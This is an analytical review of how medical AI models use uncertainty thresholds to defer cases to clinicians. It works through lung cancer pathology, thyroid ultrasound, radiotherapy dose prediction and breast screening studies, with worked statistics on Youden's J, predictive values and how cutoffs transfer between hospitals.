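The average of all five predictions is 0.67, which weakly favors squamous cell carcinoma. The predictions for the three remaining tiles average 0.92, and their average uncertainty of 0.012 is below the slide cutoff, so the model classifies the slide as squamous cell carcinoma with high confidence.

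Discarding tiles makes sense because much of a slide is not tumour. When two pathologists reviewed samples of the uncertain tiles, one group of tiles showed mostly ambiguous tumour and another showed benign lung and connective tissue, which cannot reveal the cancer's type. But the formulas do not account for how many tiles the model discards. A slide with 990 uncertain tiles and 10 low-uncertainty ones gets a confident answer if the average uncertainty of those 10 is below 0.0139. A hospital would probably want to require a minimum number of usable tiles.

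### Uncertainty as a test for mistakes

To choose the tile cutoff, the researchers ran the model on held-out slides with known diagnoses and marked each tile's prediction right or wrong. They then treated high uncertainty as a positive test for a wrong prediction. The test's sensitivity is the share of wrong predictions at or above the cutoff, and its specificity is the share of right predictions below it. From all possible cutoffs, they chose the one with the highest Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). They repeated the procedure for whole slides, and set the decision threshold between the two cancers with an ordinary Youden's J.

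Maximising J for detecting mistakes minimises the share of wrong predictions let through plus the share of correct predictions discarded. The two shares count equally, regardless of how much harm a wrong diagnosis does or how much an extra stain costs.

Equal shares still imply a particular trade-off between the two costs. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that for an ordinary diagnostic test the trade-off depends on the prevalence of the disease. Here the "disease" is a mistake, so prevalence is the model's error rate e. If a wrong answer costs W and a discarded right answer costs D, the expected cost per prediction is:

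W × e × (share of wrong answers let through) + D × (1 − e) × (share of right answers discarded)

The two shares carry equal weight only when W / D = (1 − e) / e. Stopping one error therefore counts as much in J as keeping nine right answers when the error rate is 10%, and as much as keeping 19 when it is 5%.

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 slides. A loose cutoff defers 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, for a J of 0.55. A strict cutoff defers 80 wrong answers and 180 right ones, for a J of 0.60. Choosing the cutoff with the higher J means choosing the strict one, which defers 20 more wrong answers and 135 more right ones, or nearly seven extra right answers for each extra wrong one. A laboratory willing to defer at most five right answers for each additional error caught should choose the loose cutoff.

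The implied trade-off also changes when the cutoff is used at another hospital. Without abstention, the standard model was wrong on 14.7% of patients in one external cohort and 5.9% in the other. A cutoff that maximised J in both would imply that one error matters as much as about 6 right answers in the first cohort and 16 in the second, even though nobody had changed their view of how bad a misdiagnosis is. For this reason, Smits warns against using J by default.

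*Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning*, which scores a protein that guides cancer treatment, set its cutoffs on validation data to catch more than 30% of wrong predictions while keeping as many correct ones as possible. That target is modest, but stating it openly lets clinicians challenge it.

### Five sets of cutoffs

Calculating J requires diagnoses, so Dolezal and colleagues needed labelled slides that they had not used to train the model and would not use to measure its performance. They obtained these through nested cross-validation. They held out a third of the 941 slides for measurement and divided the remaining 627 or so into five parts. They trained on four parts, found the best cutoffs on the fifth, and repeated this until they had used each part once to find cutoffs.

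This produced five tile cutoffs and five slide cutoffs. The researchers kept the lowest tile cutoff, which discards the most tiles, and the highest slide cutoff, which retains the most slides and so gives the most patients an answer. A low tile cutoff also helps slides pass any given slide cutoff, because averaging over only the least uncertain tiles can only lower a slide's uncertainty.

The highest of five estimates is an unreliable choice of threshold. Each fold has about 125 slides, so if the model gets a tenth of them wrong, the peak of J depends on only about 12 mistakes. One unusual fold can then set the final cutoff. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a study of MRI scans, also took uncertainty thresholds from Youden's J in five folds but used their median, which a single unusual fold barely affects.

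For the external tests, the researchers trained one final model on all 941 slides and used cutoffs from the smaller cross-validation models. The final model's standard deviations may differ slightly from those of the smaller models, so even a perfectly estimated cutoff might not suit it exactly.

In cross-validation at the full dataset size, the model retained between 79% and 94% of slides. The AUROC was 0.981 for retained slides, compared with 0.960 for standard models that answered every time.

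### Results at other hospitals

The first external cohort had 416 patients from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC), which collects slides from many institutions. The second had 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic, only 40 of whom had squamous cell carcinoma. Pathologists had outlined the tumour on the training slides, but here the model had to work on whole slides with no outlines.

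The table compares a standard model, which answers for every patient, with the dropout model, whose results cover only the patients it retained. Dolezal and colleagues report sensitivity, specificity and accuracy. The predictive values come from counts reconstructed from their percentages.

| | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, retained | Mayo, all patients | Mayo, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.1% | 98.4% | 82.5% | 100% |
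| Specificity | 79.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
| PPV | 81% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| NPV | 90% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 85.3% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Coverage | 100% | about 67% (estimate) | 100% | 71–95% |

Sensitivity seems to refer to different cancers in the two cohorts. The reported accuracies fit the patient numbers only if adenocarcinoma is the positive class in CPTAC and squamous cell carcinoma is the positive class at Mayo. The results are more consistent across cohorts when grouped by cancer type. The standard model recognised 91% and 97% of adenocarcinomas but only 80% and 83% of squamous cancers, and abstention nearly eliminated that difference.

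#### How many patients got an answer

Dolezal and colleagues give external coverage in their text only as a range across models trained on 100 to 941 slides: 66% to 100% for CPTAC and 70.9% to 94.6% for Mayo. They show the full-data model's coverage only in a graph, but the published percentages of 98.4%, 96.7% and 97.5% narrow it down, because few combinations of whole-number patient counts produce all three. Within the CPTAC range, those combinations correspond to coverage of 66–68%, 87–88% or 94–98%.

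The lowest of these is the most likely because, according to the paper's discussion, about one-fourth of predictions are low-confidence. If CPTAC coverage had been 87% or more, at most 18% of predictions across the two cohorts could have been low-confidence. In their preprint, Dolezal and colleagues wrote that the share could be as high as one-third.

At 67% coverage, the model answers for about 279 of the 416 CPTAC patients and is wrong about 7, whereas the standard model was wrong about 61. Correct answers also fall, from 355 to about 272, so for every two errors avoided, pathologists take over roughly three patients whom the standard model had classified correctly. This is worthwhile if the fallback is a routine stain. Coverage was well below the 79–94% seen in cross-validation, which matters for staffing. Deferring more patients was still reasonable because the model was less accurate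 on the low-confidence ones, with a best AUROC of 0.75 at any training size.

At Mayo, the deferred patients were much easier to classify. The model's AUROC on them was 0.94, so it ranked most of them correctly, and a better decision threshold might have let it classify many of them. The standard model's results also suggest a threshold problem. It missed 7 of the 40 squamous cancers despite an AUROC of 0.98, which can happen when a decision threshold chosen at one hospital doesn't suit another.

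The perfect scores at Mayo are also somewhat uncertain. Even if the model had retained all 40 squamous cases and classified every one correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them would start at 91%. With 28 retained and all correct, it would start at 88%.

#### Abstention or better use of tiles

The comparison does not isolate the effect of deferring patients, because the dropout model also discards uncertain tiles before predicting. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same TCGA and CPTAC slides and separately measured the effect of removing tiles. They grouped tiles by appearance, dropped a group that showed no clear sign of either cancer and retrained the model without it. Accuracy on CPTAC patients rose by about 8% without deferring anyone, while removing the same number of tiles at random made the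 model worse. Their method for picking tiles differs from Dolezal's, but the result suggests that some of Dolezal's gain came from ignoring uninformative tissue.

### Rare classes and unfamiliar tumours

Abstention stopped helping when one cancer was much rarer than the other. At a ratio of three to one, retained predictions had a higher AUROC than a standard model's predictions on all slides once the dataset reached 200 slides. At ten to one, the retained predictions did no better than the standard model. Dolezal and colleagues could not tell whether the imbalance itself or the small number of rare cases caused this. Their largest ten-to-one experiment had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer for training and setting the uncertainty thresholds, or about five in each inner fold.

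They also tried the lung model on cancers from other organs that still belonged to one of its two types:

| Cancers outside the lung | Slides | Accuracy, standard model | Coverage with abstention | Accuracy, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous cell | 700 | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinoma | 2,456 | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% |

The cutoffs deferred a similar share of each group but removed far more errors among adenocarcinomas. For adenocarcinomas, deferral removed about 512 errors and about 486 correct predictions. For squamous cancers, it removed 9 of only about 10 errors, along with about 229 correct predictions. High uncertainty on unfamiliar tissue therefore does not always mean that the prediction is wrong.

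#### Confident answers with no correct class

A harder test used 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so either label was wrong. The model abstained on 78.5% of them. It labelled the other 21.5% with high confidence, 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma.

An unfamiliar tumour can share enough features with one of the two cancers that all 30 dropout runs strongly favour that cancer. The standard deviation is then small, so the score does not indicate that the tissue is unfamiliar.

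A few such slides can account for many of the mistakes. Suppose a laboratory submits 950 slides from the two lung cancers and 50 from other tumours. With the estimated CPTAC coverage and accuracy, the model would give confident answers for about 637 of the 950 and get 16 wrong. It would also give confident answers for about 11 of the other 50, all of them wrong, so 5% of the slides would produce about 40% of the confident errors. According to its model card, the model is for research only and has not been validated where other tumour types are possible, such as small cell lung cancer or metastases from elsewhere.

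The model did much better on artificial slides that the researchers generated to look halfway between the two cancers, giving a confident answer on at most 0.8% of them. But the researchers had included these slides in training with random labels, so the network had learned that such images could have either label, and it had no similar training for the other tumours.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem with a separate check that rejects unfamiliar slides before classification. They tested it on 631 patients with bladder, adrenal, eye or uterine tumours, using a model that tracks how far an image lies from its training images. With their tile filter, the check separated these non-lung tumours from lung tumours with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.884 for a dropout model. To catch 99% of the non-lung tumours, the check also had to reject 39% of the lung cancers. They chose that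 cutoff using the same non-lung tumours, and they caution that the check could still miss new kinds of tumour.

### Later evidence on dropout and frozen cutoffs

Dolezal's group included the two-stage thresholding in its open-source pathology package, *Slideflow*. *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* adapted the group's dropout method to head CT scans. Later comparisons support the idea that abstention helps at unfamiliar hospitals, but they give less support for using dropout as the uncertainty score.

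Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift*, trained models to find breast cancer in lymph-node slides from some Dutch clinics and tested them on slides from others. Rejecting the least certain tiles raised accuracy at both familiar and unfamiliar clinics. Dropout had no consistent advantage over the ordinary confidence of a single network. When the unfamiliar clinics also used different scanners, the average accuracy across rejection rates was 0.961 with dropout and 0.940 with the single network. At the familiar clinics in the same experiment, it was 0.886 with dropout and 0.906 with the single network. An ensemble of five networks did better than the single network in both settings, with 0.964 at the unfamiliar clinics and 0.918 at the familiar ones. These figures come from ranking the test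 tiles by uncertainty, so they measure how well each score ranks errors but do not test a threshold fixed in advance.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on the lung slides. They applied a conformal procedure to each model, which returns one cancer type when the model's confidence is high enough and both types otherwise. They counted an answer with both types as an abstention. At the same permitted error rate, the dropout model gave about as many correct single answers as a plain network, and their distance-based model gave more. At the strictest permitted error rate, 1%, the distance-based model correctly classified about 30 more CPTAC patients than dropout did, an increase of 84%. It was also about five times faster than dropout because it processes each tile only once.

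Zhang and colleagues replaced Youden's J with the conformal procedure, so this comparison leaves Dolezal's cutoffs largely untested. It casts doubt on the choice of score but provides little evidence about whether thresholds should be fixed in training. Vanderbilt Health, whose researchers worked on the study, reports that the version published in June 2026 added slides from a Hong Kong hospital and cancers of other organs. In the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well pathologists and the model perform together when the model defers cases.

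Some researchers still adjust cutoffs to each new cohort. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (2026) describes a model that estimates how much of a lung tumour carries a protein used to select patients for immunotherapy. On the development slides, one of its warning conditions was a predicted count of fewer than 1,000 tumour cells. On 98 smaller external tissue regions, the team replaced that cutoff with the 10th percentile of the new cohort's predicted counts. The old cutoff would have been meaningless because about three in ten of these regions had a predicted total below one cell. But since the team computed the new cutoff on the test cohort, the evaluation doesn't test a cutoff chosen in advance.

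## Thyroid nodules: a percentile threshold that transferred poorly

The lung-cancer cutoffs kept errors rare at two unfamiliar hospitals, although they probably deferred more patients than the developers expected. In their thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues also fixed every cutoff before testing on another hospital's images. On those images, the model referred 63 to 84% to a radiologist, depending on the gate, and 23 to 38% of its biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules.

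Thyroid nodules are lumps in the thyroid gland, and most are benign. Doctors examine them with ultrasound and sample the suspicious ones by fine-needle aspiration, a biopsy with a thin needle. The model takes an ultrasound image cropped to the nodule and either suggests no biopsy, recommends a biopsy or passes the image to a radiologist. It doesn't receive the nodule's size or the patient's history, which normally influence the decision. The study therefore measures how well the model sorts images, but doesn't measure how many biopsies the model would have avoided.

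The development set, TN5000, has 5,000 images from the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, according to *Malignancy-Aware Dual-Task Heatmap Decoupling for thyroid ultrasound nodule detection and classification*. *SEED-Net* reports that the labels are based on biopsy or pathology. Malignant nodules appear in 3,574 images (71.5%), a much higher proportion than an ordinary clinic would see. The external set is the 614 test images of TN3K, of which 236 (38.4%) show malignant nodules. *Mamba- and ResNet-Based Dual-Branch Network for Ultrasound Thyroid Nodule Segmentation* reports that TN3K comes from Zhujiang Hospital of Southern Medical University.

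### From an 80% gate to 31% review

The team trained five networks in each of five rounds, using separate TN5000 images for training, early stopping, calibration, setting cutoffs and testing. Across the rounds, each image was in the test group once. Every step before testing adapts the system to chance features of the images it uses. Calibrating and setting cutoffs on the same images would have made the cutoffs look safer than they were, because the probabilities would have fitted those images better than new ones.

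The policy first sends an image to a radiologist if its mutual information is above the 80th percentile of the 400 threshold images. It then applies two probability cutoffs to the remaining images. The lower cutoff, always below 0.5, is chosen for a 98% NPV, and the upper cutoff, always at least 0.5, is chosen for a 95% PPV. Images below the lower cutoff get no biopsy, those at or above the upper cutoff get a biopsy, and those in between also go to a radiologist.

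If exactly 80% of the 5,000 test images passed the gate, 1,000 failed. Radiologists would have to review 1,557 images, so the other 557 must have passed the gate but had intermediate probabilities. A hospital that planned to review one image in five because it read "80% coverage" would have to review nearly one in three.

| | Malignant | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy | 14 | 429 | 443 |
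| Biopsy | 2,852 | 148 | 3,000 |
| Radiologist review | 708 | 849 | 1,557 |
| Total | 3,574 | 1,426 | 5,000 |

### Few cancers missed, but no gain in specificity

These counts determine all four metrics for the 3,443 images that received a recommendation. The table compares them with the same ensemble's metrics when it classifies every image at a cutoff of 0.5.

| | No abstention | Retained images | Deferrals counted as failures |
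|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.9% | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| Specificity | 73.6% | 74.4% | 30.1% |
| PPV | 90.0% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| NPV | 85.2% | 96.8% | 37.3% |

Sensitivity rose by nearly five points and specificity hardly changed. The retention rule explains the difference. A retained image always gets the call it would have had at 0.5, because the lower cutoff is below 0.5 and the upper cutoff is at or above 0.5. Without abstention, the ensemble finds about 3,392 cancers and misses 182. The policy kept 84% of the true positives and only 8% of the false negatives. Among benign images, it kept 41% of the correct calls and 39% of the false positives, so deferral removed nearly equal shares of right and wrong calls.

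The policy deferred 60% of benign images and 20% of malignant ones, which raised the share of cancers among retained images from 71.5% to 83.2%. That increase accounts for most of the gain in PPV. With the sensitivity and specificity measured on retained images but the original share of cancers, PPV would be 90.7%, only 0.7 points above its value without abstention. The higher share of cancers also lowered NPV, which would otherwise have been about 98.4%.

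Patients with benign nodules have the most to gain from a tool like this, because it could spare them a biopsy. The model cleared 30% of the benign images. It recommended biopsy for one in four of the benign images on which it did not abstain.

### Probability cutoffs that changed from round to round

The five rounds produced very different probability cutoffs. The intervals in brackets show how far each cutoff moved when the team resampled the 400 images it used to set the threshold.

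| Round | Gate | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0103 | 0.045 (0.038–0.294) | 0.918 (0.835–0.974) |
| 2 | 0.0071 | 0.010 (0.009–0.266) | 0.757 (0.517–0.886) |
| 3 | 0.0101 | 0.378 (0.154–0.486) | 0.728 (0.516–0.910) |
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.330 (0.097–0.489) | 0.833 (0.577–0.894) |
| 5 | 0.0111 | 0.030 (0.024–0.413) | 0.550 (0.547–0.921) |

A nodule that passes the gate with a 5% predicted probability of cancer would go to a radiologist under the round 2 cutoffs, while one with a 35% probability would get no biopsy under the round 3 cutoffs. The share of images for review ranged from 22.9% to 39.3% across the rounds.

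The gate varied much less because it is a percentile, which all 400 images contribute to, while the lower cutoff depends on a handful. An NPV of 98% allows one malignant image for every 50 cleared. The policy cleared about 9% of images, or roughly 35 of the 400, so a single malignant image among them would put the NPV below 98%.

The cutoff can jump abruptly. Suppose a team sorts its threshold images by predicted probability, lowest first, and the first two cancers rank 12th and 61st. The team can clear the first 60 images, since 59 are benign and the NPV is 98.3%. If the second cancer had ranked 50th, the team could clear at most 49 images before reaching it, and one cancer among 49 gives an NPV of 97.96%, which is too low. The cutoff would then fall to just below the first cancer, and the team would clear only 11 images.

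The PPV target was easier to meet. About 240 of the 400 threshold images lie above a typical upper cutoff, so the target allows about 12 errors and no single image has much effect. Across rounds, PPV on the test images averaged 95.1% (standard deviation 0.8 points) and NPV averaged 97.8% (standard deviation 2.1 points). Pooling the images from all five rounds gives a lower NPV, 96.8%, because the rounds that cleared more images tended to have lower NPVs.

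### How many images a 98% NPV target needs

If the true NPV were 98%, the chance that n negative calls would all be right would be 0.98ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at n = 149, so a team needs 149 negative calls without an error to support an NPV of 98% with 95% confidence. If one call is wrong, the team needs 236 calls in total.

A set of 400 TN5000 images includes about 114 benign ones, so no cutoff can yield 149 correct negative calls. Even a perfect model that cleared all 114 would only support an NPV of 97.4%. Clearing 35 images, none of them malignant, supports an NPV of 91.8%. Even with a larger set, a model with a true NPV of 99% has only a 22% chance of making 149 negative calls without an error.

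These numbers apply to a single cutoff that the team chose beforehand. Searching through many cutoffs requires a stricter test. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, describes a standard correction that divides the permitted 5% risk of a false assurance by the number of candidate cutoffs. With 20 candidates, the team would need 297 error-free calls instead of 149. The correction is conservative because neighbouring cutoffs clear mostly the same images.

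Without such a margin, a threshold that just meets its target on one dataset often misses it on the next. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) measured how often this happens for a system that answers questions from documents. The researchers split 1,000 questions in half 2,000 times. Each time, they chose a confidence threshold that met a target for wrong answers on one half, then checked it on the other. The threshold missed its target in 56 to 67% of the splits. A rule with a statistical margin missed in only 4 to 7%, but with a target of 30% wrong answers, the system answered 64% of the questions instead of 80%.

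A team that only wants to measure the NPV of a cutoff it has already fixed can use the formula in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025). The number of negative calls needed is NPV × (1 − NPV) divided by the square of the desired standard error. Dividing that number by the share of patients who get a negative call gives the total sample. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, which is too loose to distinguish an NPV of 98% from one of 94%. An interval 4 points wide takes about 190 negative calls, or roughly 2,100 images, since the thyroid policy cleared 8.9% of images.

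Related cases add less information than independent ones. TN5000 has no patient identifiers, so Sadib and colleagues could not check whether some patients contributed several images. If they did, the effective sample is smaller than 5,000, and having images of the same patient in both the training and test sets may have inflated the internal results. In rare-disease diagnosis, where cases cluster by disease, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) estimates that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 cases, and more after accounting for clustering.

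### The same policy at other prevalences

Sadib and colleagues recalculated the predictive values for other proportions of malignant nodules, assuming the policy would handle malignant and benign images as it did in TN5000. With 70% malignant nodules, PPV was 94.8% and NPV was 97.9%. With 5%, PPV was 29.3% and NPV was 99.95%.

The workload would change too, even if the model worked as well as it did at the original hospital, because the policy defers benign images three times as often as malignant ones. For 1,000 nodules, 50 of them malignant, the pooled counts imply about 575 radiologist reviews, 286 cleared nodules and 139 biopsies, 40 of which would find cancer. An ordinary clinic's nodules may also be easier or harder to classify than a cancer hospital's, which this calculation does not account for.

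### Disagreement ranked errors worse than plain probability

Sadib and colleagues chose mutual information as their main uncertainty score to test whether disagreement among networks could identify unreliable predictions. They repeated the whole procedure using the variance of the five predictions, and again using one minus the highest class probability.

| | Mutual information | Variance | One minus highest probability |
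|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0450 | 0.0362 | 0.0310 |
| AUGRC | 0.0304 | 0.0262 | 0.0230 |
| Radiologist review | 31.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| Malignant images cleared | 0.39% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| NPV (mean of rounds) | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| PPV (mean of rounds) | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The simplest score, plain probability, had the lowest AURC and AUGRC, which means it ranked errors best. Given the ensemble's accuracy of 88.8%, the AUGRC values imply that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 83% of the time with plain probability, 80% with variance and 76% with mutual information.

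Mutual information probably did worse because it misses images on which all five networks are equally uncertain. The probability cutoffs catch many of these images, which helps explain why the three policies needed similar amounts of review.

The ensemble added little, so a hospital could run one network instead of five for this task. With one minus the highest probability as the score, a single network had an average AURC of 0.0324, better than mutual information achieved with five networks. The single network's policy cleared 0.26% of malignant images and sent 33.3% of all images for review. However, the comparison covers only TN5000, and disagreement between networks could be more useful on images from elsewhere.

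#### One failure target, three workloads

The choice of score affected workload much more in Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues' *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling* (2026). Their network predicts the dose that each segment of a radiotherapy plan delivers to the body. It can take seconds or less, while a full physical simulation takes minutes, and doctors may need the result while the patient is on the table. A prediction fails if less than 95% of it agrees with the simulation to within 3 mm and 3% of the dose.

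The researchers compared dropout, an ensemble of six networks, and a single network with an extra output that estimates its own error. For each method, they used 1,510 segments to find the uncertainty threshold at which 10% of accepted segments failed. They then applied each threshold unchanged to 1,247 segments from other patients.

| | Dropout | Extra error output | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
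| Segments accepted | 45% | 60% | 77% |
| Failures among accepted segments | 7.2% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| Share of failures flagged | 77% | 66% | 49% |
| Share of good segments accepted | 48% | 64% | 82% |
| Failures among flagged segments | 19% | 22% | 30% |

With the ensemble, 23% of segments would need a full simulation, compared with 55% for dropout. But out of 1,000 segments, the ensemble would accept about 70 bad predictions and dropout about 32. All three methods met the target, which limits the failure rate among accepted segments but not the total number of failures accepted. The target was easy to meet, since these figures imply that only 13 to 14% of all predictions failed.

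Some of the gap in acceptance arose because the thresholds differed in strictness. Dropout's was stricter than intended, with 7.2% failures instead of 10%, and a looser one would have accepted more segments. The single network with the extra output had the strongest correlation between uncertainty and error (0.76, against 0.67 for the ensemble and 0.64 for dropout), but it came second on acceptance. A team choosing between scores therefore needs to compare them at the threshold it plans to use. The thresholds carried over reasonably well here, but Schneider and colleagues used a single dataset for every step, so they did not test the thresholds on data from a different hospital.

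### The frozen policy on TN3K

For the external test, Sadib and colleagues trained a new five-network ensemble on TN5000 and fixed its weights, calibration and cutoffs before running it on TN3K. They had chosen the policy with a 50% gate as their main one, and included the other gates to see how much the choice of gate mattered.

Only 126 of the 614 images (20.5%) passed the 50% gate. By the Beta formula, a gate set at the median of 400 scores would pass 45 to 55% of similar images, so chance cannot explain the drop. Of the images that passed, 26 had intermediate probabilities, which left 100 with a recommendation.

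| Gate on TN5000 | No biopsy | Biopsy | Review | PPV | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 94 | 83.7% | 76.6% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 6 | 178 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 33.7% |
| 80% | 6 | 221 | 63.0% | 62.4% | 36.6% |
| 90% | 6 | 152 | 74.3% | 77.0% | 22.2% |
| 95% | 6 | 154 | 73.9% | 77.3% | 21.9% |

The review rate falls as the gate loosens from 50% to 80%, then rises as it loosens further. Each gate has its own probability cutoffs. A looser gate admits harder images, so the upper cutoff probably had to rise to keep PPV at 95% on TN5000, which would have put more TN3K images in the intermediate range.

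Abstention prevented missed cancers, but the policy achieved this by almost never calling a nodule benign. At a cutoff of 0.5, the ensemble would have called 42 of the 236 malignant nodules benign, and every version of the policy sent all 42 to a radiologist. Of the 216 benign nodules that the ensemble would have classified correctly, the policy cleared only six. All six negative calls were correct, but so few calls only support a true NPV above about 61%.

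Even with abstention, the policy with the 80% gate recommended a biopsy for 83 of the 378 benign nodules (22%) on TN3K, compared with 10% on TN5000. PPV fell from 95.1% to 62.4%, partly because TN3K has a lower share of cancers. If the policy had recommended biopsies for malignant and benign nodules at the same rates as on TN5000, PPV would have been about 83%. The lower prevalence therefore accounts for about 12 of the 33 percentage points lost, and poorer performance for about 20.

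With the 80% gate, the model was wrong on 36.6% of the retained images, compared with 33.2% when it classified every image. PPV still rose from 54.5% to 62.4%, and NPV from 83.7% to 100% (six out of six). Both could rise while accuracy fell because nearly all the retained calls were positive, and the model's positive calls were much less reliable than its negative ones. Specificity among retained images was 6.7%, down from 57.1% without abstention.

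The gate responded to the unfamiliar images but could not correct the probabilities. The average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency grew from 1.4 percentage points on TN5000 to 19 on TN3K. When all five networks overestimate the risk of a benign nodule by a similar amount, mutual information stays low, so the gate lets the image through to a biopsy recommendation.

Some of the shift may come from how the images were cropped rather than from the hospital. The team cropped TN5000 images using rectangular boxes around the nodules and TN3K images using detailed outlines. They could not separate the effect of cropping from differences in patients, equipment or operators. One external dataset is also weak evidence of how the policy would perform at a third hospital.

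### Other frozen thresholds, and resetting them locally

Similar failures occur with other kinds of images. Rabanser tested selective classifiers under increasingly severe shifts, including a shift to cancer slides from another hospital system. As the shifts grew stronger, the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the best achievable one because the models no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones.

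*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026) describes a model that sorts photographs of the back of the eye into nine classes. With an abstention threshold set for 95% accuracy, the model reached 94.7% accuracy at 88% coverage on the study's own test images. On external images, accuracy was 85.0% at 67% coverage in one case and 66.5% at 59% coverage in another. The model deferred more of the external photographs, as the thyroid model did, but not nearly enough to keep accuracy at the target.

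Decision thresholds can fail in the same way. When Sourav and colleagues used their model to detect glaucoma, specificity fell from 92.7% on their own images to 41.1% on 800 external photographs, with sensitivity at 95.0%. A cutoff that gave 90% specificity on their validation images gave only 26.4% on the external ones. In *Cyst-X*, Pan, Durak and colleagues (2025) set cutoffs for 90% specificity on MRI scans of pancreatic cysts and tested them at centres left out of training. At one centre, specificity held at 92.4% but the model found only 12.5% of the high-risk cysts, a failure that monitoring specificity alone would have missed.

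The glaucoma model still ranked the external photographs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.885. A cutoff that gave 90% specificity on those photographs would have found 70% of the glaucoma cases. Much of the problem was therefore the cutoff, which could be corrected using local diagnoses. Restoring coverage alone would not have fixed the thyroid policy, because moving from the 50% gate to the 80% gate on TN3K cut the review rate by 21 points but also lowered PPV by 14 points.

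*TRUST* tested resetting thresholds with local diagnoses in breast screening. The team moved a model from one mammogram collection to another without retraining it, and chose its cutoffs on part of the new collection. On the rest, the model dismissed 13% of cases and met its target of keeping 98% of cancers. With 99% confidence, at most 1.06% of the dismissed cases had cancer. A comparison model with conventional training missed the 98% target even after the same resetting.

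## Breast screening: thresholds chosen for the model and the radiologist together

The thyroid team chose its cutoffs from the model's predictive values, without considering how well radiologists read the deferred images. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) based theirs on the combined accuracy of a model and a radiologist. Their model was less accurate on mammograms than the average radiologist, but the two together were more accurate than either alone.

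The data came from the German screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. About 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal exams. Vara, which sells the software, funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

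### A lower cutoff for normal exams and an upper one for warnings

The model gives each exam a score from 0 to 1. It marks exams below a lower cutoff as normal and treats those above an upper cutoff as suspicious. If a radiologist has called an exam normal but the model treats it as suspicious, the software warns the radiologist, a feature Leibig and colleagues call the safety net. The model abstains on exams that score between the cutoffs, and the radiologist decides unaided.

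The researchers set both cutoffs on validation exams from six screening sites. They described each lower cutoff by the share of cancers that scored above it, and each upper cutoff by the share of normal exams that scored below it. For each pair, they calculated the combined sensitivity and specificity of the model and radiologist, using the model's answer outside the two cutoffs and the radiologist's original decision between them. They wanted the pair that raised sensitivity most without reducing specificity, and chose one with 97% of cancers above the lower cutoff and 98% of normal exams below the upper one.

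A single radiologist in this programme misses about 13% of the cancers that two radiologists find between them. The upper cutoff recovers some of those, so a lower cutoff that lets the model clear 3% of cancers is less reckless than it looks when the model is judged alone.

The external test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other sites, weighted to match the mix in ordinary screening. The first two columns of the table show how strict each cutoff was on the validation exams.

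| Cancers above lower cutoff | Normal exams below upper cutoff | Exams cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | – | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| 99% | 99% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| **97%** | **98%** | **63.0%** | **89.8%** | **94.3%** |
| 95% | 98% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
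| 95% | 97% | 73.8% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| 97% | 95% | 63.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

With the chosen pair (in bold), sensitivity rose by 2.6 points and specificity by 1.0, and the model correctly cleared 63.0% of exams. The model and radiologist together found about 73 more of the 2,793 cancers than a single radiologist did. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, PPV rises from 7.4% to 8.7% and NPV from 99.92% to 99.93%. PPV is low because a positive call here only sends the exam to the consensus conference.

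A weaker reader can improve a stronger reader's results because the two do poorly on different exams. The model's AUROC was 0.951 on all the external exams and 0.982 on those with scores outside the two cutoffs, where it did better than the radiologist.

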